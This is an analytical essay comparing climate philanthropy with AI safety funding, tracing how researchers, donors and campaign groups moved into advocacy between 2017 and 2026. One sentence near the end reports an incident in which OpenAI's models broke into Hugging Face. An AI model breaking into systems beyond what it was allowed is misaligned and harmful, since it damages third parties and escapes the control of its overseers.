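Climate philanthropy is a closer parallel because its donors also had to choose between research, lobbying and public campaigns on a technical subject. Critics had accused American foundations of producing a movement of overly polite reformers. Between 2008 and 2011, a network of foundations gave more than $368 million, over half of it to 25 groups. Almost all of these were professional national organisations that specialised in legal and policy analysis and in negotiating in Washington. Very little of the money paid for grassroots organising. In 2010 a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions across the US economy failed, and some analysts blamed this strategy, which they said treated the public as an audience.

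Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, classified 2,502 grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015. About 27 per cent went on communication, media and mobilising the public. Direct mobilisation received about $43 million, or 8 per cent of the total. Most of the largest portion still went to established national organisations, including $10 million to the Nature Conservancy.

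The foundations funded confrontation when it had a clear target. They gave $42 million to efforts against coal, most of it for the Sierra Club's campaign to close coal-fired power plants. Grants specifically for opposing the Keystone XL oil pipeline came to only $155,000, though activists made the pipeline a national issue. This fits the view that protest can grow without foundation funding, but Nisbet notes that other grants or individual donors may have paid for some of the protest.

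The grants he lists as research or analysis add up to only roughly $30 million, about 5 per cent of the total. Some of the other grants must have paid for analysis too, since many recipients do a lot of it. Even so, these foundations put most of their money into changing policy, business and public opinion. In AI safety, by contrast, direct advocacy received less than 2 per cent of publicly listed money, though that figure is based on a narrower definition.

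So foundations do not always prefer research, and a general dislike of advocacy among rich donors cannot explain the pattern in AI safety. Two differences between climate and AI safety probably matter. Governments pay for most climate science, so climate donors can concentrate on action, while AI safety donors have had to pay for much of the research themselves. Climate donors also knew what they wanted to achieve, as did the donors who paid for hen and housing campaigns, which supports the deliberate-strategy explanation.

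Climate donors knew their goal but still backed too narrow a set of means. None of the 2,502 grants promoted nuclear power, though it plays an important part in cutting emissions in several expert projections. Nisbet also thinks that campaigns against the pipeline and fracking probably deepened the division between Republicans and Democrats, though he did not measure this effect. His judgement gives some support to AI funders who worry about making safety a partisan cause.

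Nisbet chose the foundations himself, was missing some of their records for several years, and had to classify each grant from a short description. He says that the 20 largest recipients received more than half of the money, but his totals put their share at 41 per cent. In an earlier analysis, Delfin and Tang (2007) found that foundations supported local activists as well as centrist national groups, and called the pattern "much more complicated" than critics claimed. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities*, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which paid for Nisbet's research, had given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that argues for nuclear power. Nisbet says his sponsors had no influence on the study.

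The climate foundations changed after their defeat in 2010, and smaller funders with different approaches drove much of the change. They had room to do so because the four largest of the 19 foundations accounted for only 52 per cent of the money. *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 29 foundations together pledged $4 billion in 2018. A single funder supplies most of the money in AI safety, so a similar change there would depend much more on that funder's staff changing their minds.

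## Whether people moved when money and attitudes changed

Money and attitudes have also changed in AI safety, so the field's record since 2017 is a rough before-and-after test of the rival explanations. The main questions are whether researchers or outsiders took up advocacy, and whether they did so when it gained funding and respectability or when they agreed on something to ask for.

### The advice to wait

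In September 2017 Carrick Flynn, who had spent more than a year recruiting for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. He told people who wanted to work on AI policy that most of them, however talented, could not contribute much yet. He wrote that carrying out policies was "mostly stalled" until researchers answered basic questions, such as whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or hold developers strictly liable for accidents. He described a wide consensus against proposing concrete policies too early, partly because it is hard to pass the exact opposite of a law you have just lobbied for.

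He thought a few people with a rare gift for clarifying vague questions should do that research, and most others should prepare by going to graduate school, building up their CVs and looking for influential posts, especially in the US government. He counted lobbying and party politics as useful preparation, and thought the field might one day have to mobilise on a large scale at short notice.

Flynn wrote this at the time, so it is better evidence of a deliberate strategy than a funder's account written years later. But his advice would also appeal to a cautious careerist. Until the right moment comes, nobody can tell whether someone went to graduate school to wait for it or because it was safe.

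Flynn himself did move when he ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022, campaigning mainly on preventing pandemics. He lost the Democratic primary despite more than $10 million of support from a super PAC that Sam Bankman-Fried financed.

Flynn had expected researchers to find answers first and campaigners to follow, but that is not quite what happened. People still argue about liability and national laboratories, yet California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make companies publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. A legislator can support all of that without settling any of Flynn's questions. Perhaps it took years of research to find demands that were safe to make under so much uncertainty. Or perhaps campaigners could have made them in 2017, since Flynn allowed that a few recommendations were already sound.

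### After the 2023 letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, which Elon Musk signed, asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. The pause did not happen. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), attributes this partly to the campaign coming from outside the industry, without support from core staff at the leading companies. But in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and after that it was hard to call the subject disreputable.

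Soon afterwards, in January 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. Its leaders had spent about two decades on the theory of alignment and, according to Transformer, had long treated persuading the public as a distraction. By spring 2026, Nate Soares was touring with his book and had spoken at a protest in San Francisco. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky had also met Senator Bernie Sanders at the institute's offices.

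This is the clearest case of researchers turning into campaigners, and the reason they gave was a changed view of what would work, not better pay or standing. It supports the deliberate-strategy explanation, but with a twist. Flynn thought people should turn to policy once research had succeeded, and the institute turned to it because it expected research to fail. (Yudkowsky had also been writing for the public for years, so he did not need a new temperament.)

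New campaign groups appeared too. Joep Meindertsma, who ran a Dutch software company, founded PauseAI in 2023. By the end of 2025, ControlAI, a London group that briefs legislators, had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Street protest has grown much less. The San Francisco march in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and some of their signs made sense only to insiders.

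Some people in the field still think a popular movement is a mistake. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a movement built on everyone's worries about AI would end up dropping the worry about extinction, which is the one it should keep. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

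Funders changed more slowly than the institute. Two years after the letters, the Center for AI Policy closed because nobody would fund it.

The advice to newcomers has changed as well. 80,000 Hours now lists AI safety advocacy as "sometimes recommended", for people whom it suits especially well. It wants people who have worked in legislators' offices, campaigns, journalism or public relations, and suggests that others spend about a year getting such experience. Flynn had asked people to prepare for a moment whose date he could not predict, whereas these readers can apply for jobs next year. One expert told 80,000 Hours that newcomers should meet 50 people in Washington rather than write 50 pages. But the guide is aimed more at political professionals than at researchers who might switch, as we would expect if comparative advantage explains who does what.

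### Election money

In 2025 two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group with affiliated super PACs. As The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* explains, they meant it as a counterweight to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that supports light regulation. The main donors to Leading the Future include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

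Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). The network says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). The best guess for direct advocacy across the whole field in 2025 was only $14 million to $20 million.

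Nearly a quarter of the $63 million went on one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Counting other groups, pro-safety super PACs spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him (Fortune, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who said on election night that he would not take his cues from either AI company.

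| Candidate | What the Public First network spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York | $15 million | Lost the primary |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million in the primary | Won |
| Rhett Marques, Alabama | $960,000 in the primary | Lost in November |
| Manny Rutinel, Colorado | $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| Pete Ricketts, Nebraska | $263,000 in the primary | Won |

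The figures for the last three candidates come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), a tally from the morning after the vote.

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. The comparison makes Leading the Future look more effective than it was, because it spent at least $54 million, much of it on candidates in safe seats. It is also hard to credit either network with the November results. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that after the primaries both mostly stopped backing candidates directly, and that Democrats won almost everywhere that year. Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, unseated a Republican in that wave and might have won without the $600,000.

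The lost primary did have an effect inside OpenAI. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after employees protested. The protests were also action by people already in the industry, and a count of advocacy jobs would not include them.

Public First grew quickly once somebody paid for it, which fits the explanation that people chose research because of funders' habits. But a super PAC spends most of its money on television advertisements and mail, which it can hire existing firms to produce, so it could grow this fast even if good AI lobbyists were very scarce.

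### Gifts from researchers

Staff donations are more informative because they show what individuals did. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found 302 direct donations from Anthropic employees to campaigns in federal records up to the end of March 2026. They totalled more than $880,000 and averaged over $12,500 per donor, so only about 70 people gave. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000. The favourite candidates of Anthropic's staff were Bores and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53. People at Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving also gave to them.

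Later gifts were larger. Mission Local reports that one member of OpenAI's technical staff gave $200,000 to a group supporting Bores. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave a combined total of more than $2 million to Public First's super PAC, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million.

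So at least some researchers want political action enough to pay for it, which counts against the idea that they stay in research because they think it is too early to act. They also gave most to the two politicians who had written particular AI laws, which fits the deliberate-strategy explanation. However, the gifts don't help distinguish career incentives from temperament, because a researcher can send a cheque without leaving her job or talking to a stranger. The median Anthropic donor gave campaigns $6,500, less than 1 per cent of a $700,000 pay package, and Transformer describes packages in the high hundreds of thousands as common at AI companies.

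Not everyone would call this AI safety money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic with OpenAI among the companies and investors spending money to shape the rules that will govern them. The spending is action, because its purpose is to change what governments do. Whether it is AI safety money depends on how far Anthropic's interests match the field's, and a company can sincerely want regulation that also suits it.

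Company money also comes with restrictions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer, for its article *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, that the company had barred Public First Action from using its first gift, of $20 million, to influence federal elections. The money was to pay for educating the public about AI policy. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, according to a news report that Rep. Lieu's office republished, so outsiders cannot tell exactly who paid for the campaign advertisements.

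### What a signature costs

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026), and more than 1,300 by September. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's Superintelligence Lab signed it.

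This is advocacy, but each person did very little of it. If everyone on the first list had spent an hour reading, thinking and signing, the total would be about 1,100 hours, less than two-thirds of a full-time advocate's year. The letter's value lies in who signed it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, wrote beside his signature that it helps people know that others share the worry.

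Signing carried little risk for most of them. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly supported the letter on the day it appeared (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), so their employees were agreeing with their employers, though the earliest signatories may not have known that this would happen. Signing was riskier at Meta. The company declined to comment, and Mark Zuckerberg published his opposition the same day, according to Huxiu.

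The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admires how its drafters asked only for preparation, avoided the word "pause" and left the full danger unstated. People could sign it even if they thought nobody should slow down yet. The civil-society groups that refused to name any risk in their joint submission made a similar trade-off, which thezvi thinks was worth making in the letter.

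On the first day, 267 signatories, about 24 per cent, stayed anonymous. The head of CeSIA had proposed anonymous signatures as a way for insiders to speak. Some presumably feared their employers, and others online abuse. Engadget reported that roughly half of the more than 450 Google and OpenAI employees who signed an earlier letter also withheld their names. That letter backed Anthropic in its dispute with the US defence secretary over military uses of AI. People seem to hide their names more when their employers have not endorsed the cause, though the dispute with the government may also have frightened the Google and OpenAI employees.

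The letter also doesn't show that the AI safety field moved. On the first day alone, it had nearly twice as many signatories as the 2025 estimate of the field's technical staff, so many signatories must work on other parts of AI.

There were 1,300 signatures but only one resignation in protest, which was a greater personal sacrifice. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September to warn the public, Fortune (2026) reported. He posted that his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Democrats in Congress were soon calling loudly for new rules.

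Researchers at these companies should be among the people least afraid of damaging their careers. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that they have considerable power in the labour market because their skills are hard to replace. Many could campaign for two years and then return to a good job. If few do so, a liking for the work or a reluctance to give up very high pay is a better explanation than career fears.

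### Who took the advocacy jobs

No one has published a survey of AI safety advocates' previous careers, but the public biographies of some prominent advocates follow a pattern.

| Advocate | Role | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Carson | Co-founder, Public First Action | Member of Congress |
| Chris Stewart | Co-founder, Public First Action | Member of Congress |
| Brendan Steinhauser | Head of the Alliance for Secure AI | Political strategist |
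| John Sherman | President of the AI Risk Network | Television and video production |
| Joep Meindertsma | Founder, PauseAI | Software company |
| Holly Elmore | Founder, PauseAI's US branch | Research on wild animal welfare |
| Nate Soares | Head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Alignment research |

Former politicians and strategists run the groups that deal with elections and Congress. The researchers in the table lead protests or public warnings about extinction, which bring little money or status. Their choice is hard to explain if career safety is the main motive. This suggests that the few researchers who switch do so out of conviction, and that groups that need political skill hire people who already have it.

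However, these are founders and public faces, and people who found protest groups are unusual in any field. It is not known whether researchers applied for ordinary jobs, such as junior lobbyist or press officer, and lost to people from politics. The career-incentives and temperament explanations differ on this point, and employers could settle it by checking their old applications.

Sherman's case shows how an outsider can fail to fit in. He learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, and the Center for AI Safety later hired him to run its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Any employer might have done the same, and Sherman said he regretted the words. But his departure is consistent with Schneider's model, which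 predicts that people with a different style will leave sooner.

New programmes may bring in more such people. They include the MATS track for generalists, the Kairos and Constellation residency, and the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course for people who make videos about AI safety for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Frame's co-founder, Akshyae Singh, told Transformer that people in the field rarely try anything without firm proof that it works. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the San Francisco march, was a Frame fellow. These programmes are too new to have launched many careers.

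### Other things that changed at the same time

AI also became far more capable between 2017 and 2026, alongside the changes in money and respectability. The signatories of the July letter wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Both the deliberate-strategy and the career-incentives explanations predict more advocacy when people expect very powerful AI sooner.

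The public turned against AI too. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll in November that AI would do society more harm than good. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports an earlier poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which between 60 and 65 per cent in each state agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. An advocacy group that favours regulation helped run that poll, and it is easy to agree with a pollster's statement. Even so, advocacy is easier in 2026 than it was in 2020, and people with no connection to the field now do similar work. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC of technology workers and trade unions, started in June with $5 million, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026).

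Members of Congress are also more willing to discuss the subject. The head of CeSIA counts 40 who have publicly talked about AI as capable as people or about losing control of it, up from a handful in early 2023. If that handful was five, the number doubled roughly every 14 months up to the middle of 2026, not every five and a half months as he says. Advocates may have caused some of the rise, and some of it may have drawn more people into advocacy.

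Opponents also provoked part of the spending. Leading the Future's attack on Bores encouraged wealthy supporters to spend millions backing him, and his defeat mobilised more of them. Donors who gave to beat a rival had not necessarily changed their minds about research.

Several of the moves came before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so that incident cannot have caused them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to communications in early 2024, and Public First Action started in 2025. Leaders ranked advocacy among the areas most in need of resources in February 2026, and Anthropic's staff had given their $880,000 by the end of March. The employees' letter came about a week after the disclosure and probably owed a good deal to it.
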